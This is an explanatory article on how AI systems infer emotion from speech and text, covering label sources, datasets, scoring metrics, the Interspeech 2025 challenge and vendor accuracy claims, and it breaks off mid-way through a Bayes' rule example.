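# Inferring human emotion from speech and text: how accurate AI systems are, where they fail, and how they use the result

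## Emotional states, labels and scores

Emotion recognition software takes a recording or transcript and infers how a person feels from the sound of their voice, their words, or both. The output is usually a word such as "angry" or a number on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Some conversational systems then use it to adjust their replies.

A speaker's felt emotion (what she reports feeling), intended emotion (what she set out to express) and perceived emotion (what listeners or readers judge her to feel) can all differ. Suppose two colleagues argue over how to run a project, and one ends the argument by saying, "Fine, do it your way." If asked, she may say she felt hurt but tried to sound content because she wanted the argument over. Her colleague may hear irritation, and so may a stranger who listens to a recording.

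These answers can all be correct at once. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) treats them as observations of different things, and calls the choice of which one a model has to match the "label-authority problem". It separates that choice from reliability, which is how consistently people apply a label. Five listeners could all agree that the speaker sounds irritated without settling whether she felt hurt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) similarly distinguishes self-reported from third-party labels, which often differ.

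The wider field is affective computing. Rosalind Picard defined it in *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report of the MIT Media Laboratory, as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In her 1997 book of the same name, she narrowed the last part to "deliberately influences". In a memoir for the first issue of the field's IEEE journal, Picard (2010) recalled that one reviewer thought the report better suited to an in-flight magazine, and that she renamed her research group after the idea in August 1995.

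### Categories, scales and cues

Researchers describe an emotion either with a category, a word from a fixed list, or with positions on a few numerical scales. The lists differ between datasets. *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) uses eight categories for speech: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprise and disgust. Annotators for *CEI* (2026), a test of whether language models understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, chose from psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, which include trust and anticipation but not neutral.

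Some datasets use longer lists. In MSP-Podcast, a large corpus of English podcast speech that Busso, Lotfian and colleagues describe in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025), raters pick one primary emotion from nine options, including "other". *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that they also mark secondary emotions from a list of seventeen, which adds words such as frustrated, disappointed and annoyed. None of these lists includes resignation, a natural reading of "Fine, do it your way". A rater who hears resignation has to choose a similar emotion, such as sad or disappointed, and a model trained on that label learns the substitute. Livingstone and Russo acknowledge that theorists have criticised the division of emotion into discrete kinds, but defend it as a practical choice for building and labelling a dataset.

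The two most widely used scales are valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and activation, which is how calm or excited it is. Many papers call activation "arousal". A third scale, dominance, records how much in control the person feels or sounds. Raters of MSP-Podcast use seven points for each scale. Annotators scored *EmoTale* (2025), a Danish corpus of enacted speech, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

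Scales can describe states that a list of labels has no word for. For example, resignation can be scored as unpleasant and calm, and cold fury as unpleasant and excited. But scales also lose information. Valence and activation alone barely separate fear from anger, because both are unpleasant and excited, so a system that has to respond differently to a frightened caller and an angry one also needs dominance or a category.

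Evidence for any of these descriptions is either acoustic or lexical. Acoustic cues are in how someone says something, such as pitch, loudness, tempo and voice quality. Lexical cues are in the words themselves. Taken literally, the words in the example are a concession, and "fine" is a positive word, but a loud, clipped delivery would suggest the opposite.

The RAVDESS recordings show how researchers can separate lexical cues from acoustic ones. Each of 24 professional actors spoke the same two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in all eight emotional tones. The sentences have seven syllables each and match in word frequency and familiarity. According to *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, they are also neutral in meaning. The lexical cues therefore stay constant while the acoustic cues vary, and transcripts of the eight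 versions of a sentence would be identical. A text message is the opposite case because it has lexical cues but no acoustic ones.

Some projects tell their raters what to listen for. The guidelines for *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), a corpus of speech by people with Alzheimer's disease, list expected cues for each emotion. Sadness is expected to have low pitch with little variation, low loudness and a slow rate. Fear is expected to have high, widely varying pitch, high loudness and a fast rate, and joy widely varying pitch, high loudness and a moderate rate. Raters who follow the list will tend to mark slow, quiet speech as sad, so a model that later labels such speech "sad" may be reproducing the guidelines as much as detecting the speaker's state.

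### Who supplies the labels

A speech emotion classifier maps a recording to an emotion category or to valence and activation scores. It learns from labeled recordings, so whoever supplied the labels decided what it learns to predict.

When actors make the recordings, the label usually comes from their instructions. In the RAVDESS sessions, a screen displayed the sentence and the requested emotion for four and a half seconds, then the actor spoke after a count-in. Livingstone and Russo told the actors to use whatever technique they had trained in, to take as long as they needed, and to feel the emotion as they spoke. Some of them may well have felt it, but the label shows only which emotion was requested.

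Telling speakers which emotion to express lets researchers collect the same number of recordings of each emotion, which ordinary conversation would not provide. Emozionalmente, the Italian corpus that Giordano and colleagues study, has 6,902 clips from 431 speakers, with 986 for each of seven requested emotions.

Hired or volunteer listeners supply the second and most common kind of label. Several people judge each clip, and researchers then combine their judgements into a target for the model. In Emozionalmente, 829 listeners took part, and each clip received five judgements. If three listeners choose joy and two choose surprise, researchers can use the plurality, the most frequent answer, and label the clip "joy". They can also keep the whole distribution, 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise. Keeping only the plurality loses the minority answers and the margin between them and the winner. It also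 requires a rule for ties. Giordano and colleagues take the tied category that comes first in their numbering, which makes the experiment repeatable but doesn't mean that listeners favoured that category over the others in the tie.

MSP-Podcast has only listeners' labels, since nobody told the podcast speakers what to express or asked them afterwards what they felt. At least five crowd workers rate each clip. Their valence, activation and dominance ratings are averaged, as *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) explains, and clips with no clear majority for a category go into a separate class, "mixed". Averages hide disagreement much as pluralities do. A valence score of 4 on the seven-point scale can mean that everyone heard something neutral, or that half the raters heard pleasure and half displeasure.

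How researchers handle the disputed clips affects every later score. *MATER* (2025) reports that the category task of a 2025 competition on this corpus excluded clips on which raters did not agree and clips they had marked "other". Such a test measures performance only on speech whose emotion listeners could agree on. "Fine, do it your way", said in an ambiguous tone, would probably be excluded, but a deployed system would still have to handle it.

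Readers label text much as listeners label speech. The CEI annotators were asked what emotion the speaker "most likely" feels, given the situation, the roles and the utterance. Their answers are perceived labels because they are readers' judgments of what the speaker feels. Similarly, the Danish annotators of *EmoTale* were asked to name the intended emotion, but their labels record the emotion they thought was intended. *EmoTale* stores the enacted emotion separately, so the two can be compared.

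Speakers rarely label their own emotions. El-Tawil and colleagues know of just two audio datasets with self-reports on the valence and activation scales, MuSE and IEMOCAP. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) and the paper by El-Tawil and colleagues describe how MuSE was collected. In it, 28 students at the University of Michigan recorded one session during final exams and one afterward. They watched short videos and answered questions meant to evoke emotion, in monologues that averaged about two minutes. After each monologue, the students rated their own valence and activation, and crowd workers later rated the recordings as well.

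IEMOCAP consists of acted conversations. For its self-reports, speakers later watched their own recordings and rated 2,411 of the 10,039 segments. A student who rates a monologue just after finishing it draws on a fresh memory of the feeling, while a performer who watches a recording also sees and hears what an outside observer would. The performer's self-report is therefore probably closer to a rating of how the emotion is perceived by others.

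Even a self-report given promptly has limits. In her memoir, Picard remarks that many people cannot accurately tell what they feel, a condition called alexithymia, and that psychologists relied on questionnaires while knowing the answers were unreliable. She turned to sensors such as wristbands that measure skin conductance. Skin conductance is a sensitive measure of bodily activation, but joy, fear and anger all involve activation. In this field, "felt emotion" therefore means only the person's own report, including any errors of insight or candour.

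### What the operator lets the system receive

A system's operator is the company or person that runs it and decides what input it receives and what it may do. The colleague's remark could also come up in a call or chat with an automated assistant.

If the operator supplies only a transcript, a language model can work with the words and the surrounding conversation. The transcript omits pitch, tempo and the length of the pause before "fine", and a better model cannot recover them. If the operator supplies the audio, a speech emotion classifier can score it, or an audio language model, which takes both sound and text as input, can process the voice and the words together. The operator may also supply earlier conversations, which could contain the dispute that led to the remark. They could also show how this person ordinarily talks, so that the system can compare a loud "fine" with the speaker's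 usual loudness instead of with an average over strangers. The MuSE researchers similarly began each session by recording the student without any emotional material, as a baseline.

The operator also controls how the system uses the result. Picard's 1995 report describes a hypothetical computer piano teacher that offers harder exercises to a student who is interested and pleased, and slows down and encourages one who is frustrated and making mistakes. An operator could let the system adapt in this way, restrict it to logging the inferred emotion, or have it pass the conversation to a human. A wrong guess does much more harm when it changes the reply than when it sits in a log that nobody reads.

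### Scoring a classifier

Researchers score a model by running it on labelled clips that were not used to train it and comparing its outputs with the labels. The score measures agreement with that kind of label. A high score against listeners' votes indicates that the model predicts those votes well, but it is evidence about speakers' feelings only to the extent that listeners judge them correctly.

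The simplest score is accuracy, the share of clips for which the system's output matches the label. Accuracy is misleading when one category is common. If 80 of 100 clips are labeled neutral and 20 angry, a classifier that always outputs "neutral" is 80% accurate but detects none of the angry clips.

Precision and recall expose the problem. For a given category, precision is the share of the clips the classifier assigned to it that belong there, and recall is the share of the clips that belong there that the classifier assigned to it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

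F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) reports that entries to a 2024 competition on MSP-Podcast competed on macro-F1.

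For the classifier that always outputs "neutral", neutral precision is 80/100 = 0.80 and neutral recall is 80/80 = 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Angry recall is 0/20 = 0. Angry precision is undefined because the classifier never outputs "angry", and by the usual convention the angry F1 is 0. The macro-F1 is the average of 0.89 and 0, about 0.44.

A second classifier might find 15 of the 20 angry clips but also mark 15 of the 80 neutral clips as angry. It would get 65 neutral and 15 angry clips right, so its accuracy would also be 80%.

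| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, neutral | F1, angry | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "neutral" | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Finds 15 of 20 angry clips, with 15 false alarms | 80% | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The two classifiers have the same accuracy but clearly different macro-F1 scores. The second classifier's precision for anger is only 0.50, so half of its "angry" outputs are wrong. That proportion would rise if the base rate of anger (the share of clips that are angry) fell below 20 in 100. Some papers instead report unweighted average recall, which averages recall across the classes and ignores precision. It is 0.50 for the first classifier and 0.78 for the second.

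When a label is a distribution of votes, there is no single right answer. Giordano and colleagues' measures include the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the listeners' vote shares. Lower scores are better. For the clip with 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise, a model that outputs those same proportions scores 0, while a model that puts all its probability on joy scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, even though joy got the most votes.

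Valence and activation are numbers, and for these the standard measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. For two sets of ratings x and y of the same clips, it is

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²]

Here cov is the covariance, which is large when the two sets rise and fall together, and var is the variance, the spread of each set around its own mean. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative value means one set tends to fall when the other rises.

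The CCC is stricter than ordinary correlation. Suppose listeners rate the valence of three clips at 2, 4 and 6, and a model outputs 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the outputs rise in step with the ratings. The CCC is only 0.84, because every output is one point too high and the squared difference between the means increases the denominator. A model that outputs 3, 4 and 5 has the right mean and the right order but understates the extremes, and its CCC is 0.80. A model that outputs 4 for every clip, much like the classifier that always outputs "neutral", has zero covariance with the ratings and therefore a CCC of zero.

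Researchers use the CCC to compare different pairs of ratings. *EmoTale* uses it to measure agreement between annotators, while El-Tawil and colleagues use it to compare a model's outputs with self-reports, and self-reports with observers' ratings. Anyone reporting a CCC of 0.6 for a model therefore needs to state whether the model was compared with listeners' ratings or the speaker's own.

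## Speech classifiers: from vocal cues to an emotion label

### From waveform to label

Suppose a speech emotion classifier receives a two-second recording of "Fine, do it your way". The recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that traces air pressure over time. At 16,000 numbers per second, the rate at which Busso and colleagues store MSP-Podcast, the recording contains 32,000 numbers. The acoustic cues are patterns that span hundreds or thousands of them.

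Pitch depends on how fast the speaker's vocal folds vibrate, and software estimates it from how often the waveform repeats. It estimates loudness from the height of the waveform, and tempo from the number of syllables per second and the length of the pauses. Voice quality, meaning whether a voice sounds breathy, creaky or tense, is harder to define. Engineers measure it by how regular the vibrations are and how much noise accompanies them. An irritated "fine" might be short and loud, with a sharp fall in pitch and a tense voice.

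Earlier classifiers took measurements like these, chosen by researchers, as their input. Most newer classifiers start from a pretrained speech encoder, a neural network that has already been trained on a large amount of speech and converts a waveform into vectors (lists of numbers). Three common encoders, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, learned without emotion labels, by inferring what was in hidden stretches of audio. In training, wav2vec 2.0 picked the real fragment out of a set of decoys, while HuBERT predicted which group of similar sounds the fragment belonged to. WavLM had the same task as HuBERT, but some of its training recordings had added noise or a second voice.

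Filling the gaps requires information about the voice, the manner of speaking and the words, so the vectors contain both acoustic and lexical cues. *Improving Speech Emotion Recognition Through Cross Modal Attention Alignment and Balanced Stacking* (Ueda, Lima and colleagues, 2025) lists 60,000 hours of training speech for HuBERT, 94,000 for WavLM and 5 million for Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, whose encoder many emotion classifiers use. MSP-Podcast, which is very large for a corpus with emotion labels, has 409 hours.

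The large version of WavLM outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers about every 20 milliseconds, or roughly 100 vectors for the two-second remark. The classifier needs a single vector for the whole clip, so it pools these vectors over time. Liu, Gu and colleagues, in *Interactive Fusion of Multi-View Speech Embeddings via Pretrained Large-Scale Speech Models*, take the plain average. This gives the silence before "fine" as much weight as an equally long stretch of the word. It also discards the order of the vectors, although each vector already reflects some of the surrounding speech. Ueda and colleagues use attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights the classifier learns, so some moments can count more than others.

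Tracking how speech changes over a clip seems to help a little. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes ASOM, which compares a recording with emotion labels written as text. It combines an average over the whole clip with averages for 64 shorter segments. Removing the segment averages lowered its macro-F1 by 0.022.

A few further layers turn the pooled vector into the output. For categories, the network computes a score s for each emotion and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

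p(j) = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

For "Fine, do it your way", a classifier with eight categories might compute scores of 2 for neutral, 1.5 for angry, 1 for sad, 0.5 for contempt and −1 for each of the other four. The probabilities are about 0.42 for neutral, 0.25 for angry, 0.15 for sad, 0.09 for contempt and 0.02 for each of the rest. The label is "neutral", and an operator who stores only the label loses the information that the classifier put more than half of the probability on other emotions.

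For valence, activation and dominance, the classifier outputs three numbers. In *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025) limit each number to between 0 and 1, then rescale it to the seven-point scale. One network can output both emotion categories and these scores. In *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, Omidi and Hansen (2026) built such a classifier on a small version of WavLM. It reduces each clip to 256 numbers, then passes them to one branch for nine categories and another for the three scales.

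During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Developers can let the algorithm change the encoder too, which they call fine-tuning, or freeze the encoder and train only the layers after it. Freezing the encoder takes little computing. In *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Whisper in about 15 hours on a graphics processor. Other researchers can reuse a trained classifier on new recordings. *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026), for example, applies a wav2vec 2.0 model already fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast to athletes' post-match interviews.

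### Why activation is easier to detect than valence

An excited speaker breathes harder and tightens the muscles around the larynx, which makes the voice louder and higher, and usually faster. Several acoustic cues therefore rise with activation, the level of excitement in an emotion. Valence, how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, has no such consistent cues. A football fan celebrating a goal and a driver shouting at someone who has hit his car can be equally loud, high and fast. A contented voice can also be as slow and quiet as a gloomy one, so listeners often need the words to tell such emotions apart.

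Results on spontaneous Finnish speech fit this explanation. Audio models from the 2024 MSP-Podcast competition, fine-tuned on Finnish recordings, reached a CCC of 0.689 for activation but only 0.270 for valence. *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a system with both audio and text features reached 0.428 for valence on the same data but did no better on activation (0.688). The two systems may differ in more than the text, so the words may not account for the whole gain in valence.

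On English podcast speech, the gap between activation and valence has largely disappeared. Using only WavLM, Liu and colleagues obtained 0.656 for activation and 0.643 for valence on their development clips. ASOM, which also takes only audio, scored higher for valence (0.735) than for activation (0.674). However, ASOM uses the encoder from Whisper, which was trained to transcribe speech, so it can pick up lexical cues even though it receives only sound. Its scores therefore don't show that tone of voice conveys pleasantness as well as it conveys excitement.

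The mix of emotions in the training clips also affects accuracy. Lertpetchpun and colleagues first trained a model on every available clip, then on a smaller set with equal numbers from each emotion category. On validation clips, the CCC for valence rose from 0.557 to 0.733, while the CCC for activation barely changed. A low CCC for valence may therefore partly result from a training set with a lot of neutral speech.

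### Acted and natural speech

In many emotion corpora, such as RAVDESS, actors read fixed sentences. Busso and colleagues argue that such recordings are often exaggerated or stereotyped, and that scripts leave little room for the variety of ordinary speech. They built MSP-Podcast over ten years as an alternative, and its final version has 267,905 speaking turns from at least 3,641 speakers. IEMOCAP, the corpus of acted conversations, has about 12 hours of speech from ten speakers.

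The collection started with 6,007 podcasts, talk shows and lectures on subjects from sport to personal struggles, all with licences that allow redistribution. Software split them into speaking turns and removed those with music, too much noise or several speakers. The researchers wanted turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because shorter ones give raters too little context to judge an emotion and longer ones may contain more than one. They then used existing emotion classifiers to search for turns likely to express particular emotions, since a random sample would have been mostly neutral. Crowd workers rated the early turns. Trained students later took over, and the researchers checked their performance every week.

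Even unprompted podcast speech differs from private conversation, because the speakers know they have an audience and the recordings are cleaner than most phone calls. The search also favours speech in which an earlier classifier found emotion, so it tends to leave out emotional speech that the classifier missed. Raters hear each turn in isolation, so they would judge the colleague's remark without hearing the argument that led to it.

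Speech emotion classifiers can score much lower on natural speech than on acted speech. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested emotion2vec+ large, a ready-made classifier. Its macro-F1 was 0.235 on MSP-Podcast, a corpus of natural speech, but averaged 0.667 over 21 other corpora, many of them acted. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the classifier's training data included 17 of the 21 corpora, and some of the 21 have as few as three labels. Even so, the 0.667 average is a poor guide to how the classifier performs on podcast speech.

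### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

The largest recent comparison of classifiers on natural speech was a challenge at Interspeech, an annual conference on speech research. Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) organised it and summarised the results in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. The challenge attracted 93 research teams and had two tasks. One was to assign each clip to one of eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness or surprise. The other was to predict the average ratings for valence, activation and dominance.

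All the clips came from MSP-Podcast. According to *MATER*, teams received 84,260 training clips from 2,112 speakers and 31,961 development clips from 714 speakers. The test set had 3,200 clips, 400 for each category, and the organisers withheld its labels and transcripts. The training data were much less balanced, with 29,243 neutral clips and only 1,120 fearful ones. A classifier that did well in training by favouring "neutral" would therefore do badly on the test.

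Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *MEDUSA*, describe the winning entry for the category task. Lertpetchpun and colleagues won the other task.

| Entry | Task | Score on the official test set |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Categories | Macro-F1 0.329 |
| Ueda and colleagues, 12 models and a model to combine them | Categories | Macro-F1 0.409 |
| Feng and colleagues, three models (top three) | Categories | Macro-F1 above 0.41 |
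| Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, 14 models (first) | Categories | Macro-F1 0.432 |
| Organisers' baseline | Valence, activation, dominance | Mean CCC 0.580 |
| Liu and colleagues (third) | Valence, activation, dominance | Mean CCC 0.596 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, two models (first) | Valence, activation, dominance | Mean CCC 0.608 |

On categories, the winner's macro-F1 was about 0.10 higher than the baseline's. Feng and colleagues report a single model with a macro-F1 just above 0.4, so most of that improvement did not require combining many models. In a similar competition in 2024, the best team reached only about 0.35, though on different test clips. Some of the differences between entries may be due to chance. When Ueda and colleagues retrained the baseline, it scored 0.284 instead of 0.329, a drop nearly half as large as the winner's lead over the official baseline.

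The winner beat the baseline by less than 0.03 on the three scales. Dominance was the hardest for both prize-winning teams, with a CCC of about 0.49. Valence seems to have been the easiest for both, although their published scores disagree. Liu and colleagues report 0.671 for valence and 0.624 for activation, whereas Lertpetchpun and colleagues report 0.642 for valence and 0.683 for activation. The baseline's valence and activation scores are also reversed between the two papers, so one of them has probably swapped the columns. The error seems to be in the second paper, which defines activation as running from negative to positive and valence from calm to active.

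### What the scores mean for one recording

The winning category system correctly labeled 43.19% of the 3,200 test recordings. Random guessing among eight equally common categories would be right 12.5% of the time. The system clearly extracts information from the recordings, but it mislabels more than half of them.

Accuracy is higher when common emotions dominate. The three-model system by Feng and colleagues was 57% accurate on development clips, more than half of which were neutral or happy. But the same imbalance makes labels for rare emotions less trustworthy. Suppose a classifier recognises 43% of the clips in every category and spreads its errors evenly over the other seven labels. On the balanced test, 43% of its "fear" labels would be correct. In the challenge's training data, fear makes up about 1.7% of the clips with one of the eight labels, and at that rate only about 8% of the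 "fear" labels would be correct. Real errors are not spread so evenly, but labels for a rare emotion will still be unreliable unless the classifier almost never mistakes a common emotion for it.

Scores also depend on how much the raters disagreed. Omidi and Hansen measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all raters give the same answer and 1 when their answers spread evenly over all nine categories. Five raters who split three to two would produce about 0.31, and a split of two, one, one and one would produce about 0.61. (Their calculation also gives some weight to secondary emotions.) In their two test sets, 26% and 34% of the clips had entropy above 0.6. On the first set, a conventionally trained classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.327 on low-entropy clips, 0.243 on medium-entropy clips and 0.145 on high-entropy clips. The last score is low partly because the test's "correct"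 answer to a disputed clip may rest on two votes out of five.

For such clips, the probabilities are more useful to check than the top label. Bellver-Soler and colleagues use log loss, which penalises a system for assigning low probability to the answers listeners gave. ASOM's log loss of 1.507 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 22% on the category a listener chose. A system that always gave the overall frequency of each category, whatever the recording, would reach about 16%. The log loss of emotion2vec+ large corresponds to about 1%, so it often assigned high probability to answers that few or no listeners gave. The fixed frequencies would give an operator a better measure of certainty than its probabilities.

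A CCC can be turned into a typical error in a similar way. If a model's outputs have the same mean and spread as the listeners' ratings, then

typical error = spread of the ratings × √(2 × (1 − CCC))

With a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale and a CCC of 0.6, roughly the winning entry's average, the root-mean-square error is 0.89 points. Always giving the average rating would give an error of 1 point, so the model is only slightly more accurate for an individual clip. It is more useful for ranking clips. If ratings and outputs follow a normal distribution, the model would put about 70% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A call centre could therefore use it to compare average valence across thousands of calls with more confidence than to decide how one caller sounds.

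### What the best entries did

Most of the successful entries gave their models text as well as sound. Whisper transcribed each clip, and a text encoder such as RoBERTa turned the transcript into vectors (embeddings), which the classifier combined with those from the speech encoder. Adding text raised Feng and colleagues' macro-F1 on the development clips from 0.383 to 0.402 with Whisper as the speech encoder, and from 0.376 to 0.389 with WavLM. Ueda and colleagues found that combining a speech encoder with a text encoder worked better than combining two speech encoders. Whisper with RoBERTa scored 0.417 on balanced samples of the development clips, while HuBERT with Whisper scored 0.347.

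Liu and colleagues instead combined three speech encoders without any text, arguing that noise would produce faulty transcripts. They finished third, only 0.012 behind the winner, which shows that explicit transcripts were not essential for the three scales, perhaps because the speech encoders already capture some of the words.

The entries also used ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained 14 models, 12 of which used text. On their own balanced test clips, the best single model had a macro-F1 of 0.440, and a vote among all 14 gave 0.439. Training a small additional model to weight each model's output separately for each emotion raised the score to 0.472. Combining only seven models gave almost the same score, 0.467. On the official test, the full system's score fell to 0.432, a drop larger than the gain from combining the models.

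Because the training clips were so unevenly spread across emotions, teams had to stop their models from favouring neutral speech. Ueda and colleagues weighted each error by the inverse of the category's frequency, so an error on a fearful clip counted about 26 times as much as one on a neutral clip. Lertpetchpun and colleagues instead discarded clips from the common categories until all categories were the same size. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained first on all the clips with milder weights, then on balanced samples.

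Balancing improves results on a balanced test but can worsen them on other data. The combined system by Ueda and colleagues had their best macro-F1 on balanced development samples, 0.430, but its accuracy was 49.8% on the full development set, which has a natural mix of emotions. One of their individual models reached 54.7% accuracy on the full set, despite a macro-F1 of only 0.374 on the balanced samples. An operator whose callers are mostly calm might prefer that model to the combined system, which did well in the competition.

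The teams also used clips that listeners disagreed about. Almost a fifth of the training clips (15,932) had no agreed category, and a classifier that needs one correct answer per clip cannot learn from them. Feng and colleagues trained on the distribution of listeners' votes instead, as did Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues. When Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues went back to a single label per clip in four of their models, the average macro-F1 fell from 0.421 to 0.389, the largest drop from any change they tried on these models.

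Other results make the benefit look less certain. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained a model to predict the three scales, removing the disputed clips and those marked "other" from the training set lowered the mean CCC by just 0.001. When Omidi and Hansen replaced single labels with votes, macro-F1 barely changed on their first test set (0.287 against 0.284) and dropped clearly on the second, but the predicted probabilities moved much closer to the listeners' votes on both. They also found that some of the conventional classifier's score came from correctly labelling clips as "other", which the challenge left out. Training on votes therefore seems most useful to operators who intend to use the probabilities.

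Feng and colleagues made two changes to the training data, which together raised macro-F1 only from 0.401 to 0.406. They joined or overlapped clips of common and rare emotions and averaged the clips' votes, and they randomly ignored some of the votes for common emotions.

### Results since the challenge

Studies from 2026 use a newer version of MSP-Podcast and different test clips, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those from the challenge. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested a range of systems on the same 3,113 clips with the same eight categories. A single newly trained DeepSER model, the type that Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues had combined in their ensemble, had a macro-F1 of 0.400 (95% confidence interval 0.369 to 0.429). ASOM scored 0.383, or 0.402 in a version that also received a transcript, and a fine-tuned WavLM scored 0.333. The best audio language model without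 extra emotion training scored 0.311.

The intervals for DeepSER and both versions of ASOM overlap heavily, so the test does not show which is most accurate. ASOM is clearly faster, answering twenty questions about a clip in 13 milliseconds, compared with 329 for DeepSER. It also accepts new labels without retraining, although it rarely chooses emotions missing from its training data.

Omidi and Hansen kept "other" as a ninth category, which makes the task harder. Their best scores were 0.348 on one test set and 0.318 on the other. They got these by training first on the clips raters agreed on or by giving those clips more weight. None of the 2026 scores exceeds the 0.432 from the challenge. Differences in clips and categories could hide some progress, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

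### Vendors' accuracy claims

Companies that sell emotion recognition sometimes quote much higher figures. Biometric Update's *The rise of emotion as a trust signal* reports that Valence AI, a company whose software classifies callers' emotions from live speech, claims 92% accuracy on its internal benchmarks. The company trained its models on its own speech datasets, which it says reflect a range of demographic groups and neurotypes.

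Biometric Update points out that such a figure is not directly comparable with academic results. It depends on how the company defines each emotion, how many categories there are, who is speaking and whether the speech is acted. It also depends on the mix of emotions, since a classifier that favours "neutral" can score well on a test made up mostly of neutral calls. The figure could be accurate for an easy test and still be a poor guide to performance on a difficult one.

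Independent results on natural speech are much lower. Biometric Update cites a 2024 study of spontaneous voice messages in which the best model reached 42.58% unweighted accuracy (also called unweighted average recall). The Interspeech winner had similar accuracy on different recordings. An internal benchmark can't establish that Valence AI's software is better than these systems, though it may well be. An operator could find out more by having several people label a random sample of its own calls, then checking the software's precision and recall for each emotion the operator intends to act on.

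### What researchers want to build and what they test on

Academic work has a related problem, since the recordings often have little to do with the applications researchers cite. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 papers on speech emotion recognition, drawn at random from well-known publication venues, and recorded each paper's stated motivation, the emotions it studied and the datasets it used. The most common motivation was to help interactive systems, such as voice assistants, respond more naturally. Others included uses in healthcare, emergency and customer service calls, education and entertainment.

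About 64% of the papers used at least one of the same six datasets, and 35% used nothing else. Four of the six contain acted speech, including IEMOCAP, which appeared in 41% of the papers. None of the six was made for studying how people talk to a voice assistant, and the survey cites evidence that people express emotion more subtly to chatbots than to other people. Sixteen papers gave healthcare as a motivation. A health application has to detect how a patient actually feels, but 11 of those 16 papers tested their systems almost entirely on acted speech.

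Wong and colleagues accept that shared datasets let researchers compare new methods with old ones. Even that advantage is doubtful for IEMOCAP. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites a finding that 80.77% of papers reported results on IEMOCAP that others could not reproduce, mainly because the dataset has no standard division into training and test clips. MSP-Podcast has official divisions and natural speech, but its speakers are talking to hosts, guests and audiences.

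The survey recommends that researchers either collect suitable recordings or choose applications that suit the ones they have. For a voice assistant, they could record volunteers who believe they are talking to a computer while a hidden person controls its replies. Papers from before 2016 more often used recordings made specially for the study. Wong and colleagues suggest using acted corpora to study how television dramas portray emotion, since the speech in dramas is also acted.

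## Inferring emotion from words

Transcripts helped many of the Interspeech entries, but a system may have only text to work with, such as a transcript, a chat message or an email. It then has to rely on the words, the events they describe and whatever came before them.

### From a message to an emotion

One common method is to fine-tune a text encoder such as RoBERTa on labelled messages. As in the speech classifiers, a final layer then computes a score s for each emotion. When a message can have several labels, the classifier usually converts each score into a probability separately, with a function called the sigmoid:

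p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Unlike softmax probabilities, these don't have to add up to 1, so the classifier can label a message both sad and angry, or neither.

The other common method is to ask a language model. The operator writes a prompt that contains the message and a question such as "Which emotion does the writer most likely feel?", and the model generates an answer by predicting likely next words. It doesn't need training on emotion labels, because the text it learned from contains many descriptions of events and how people felt about them. Developers often add some labelled examples to the prompt.

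Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "Sam got the team lead job. I'm happy for him." The only explicit emotion word is "happy". But a day earlier, she had asked the assistant to help her apply for the same job. Sam's success means she didn't get it, and people who lose out to a colleague are usually disappointed. She had also written that she was applying only because her manager insisted, and that she dreaded being chosen, so she may be relieved.

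Bayes' rule describes how such evidence should combine:

p(emotion | words, context) ∝ p(emotion | context) × p(words | emotion)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how likely each emotion is before the system takes the wording into account, and the second is how likely a person with that emotion is to choose those words. Suppose the chance of writing "I'm happy for him" is 0.8 for a happy person, 0.6 for a relieved one and 0.4 for a disappointed one, since disappointed people often write it out of politeness. With some invented starting probabilities, the results are:

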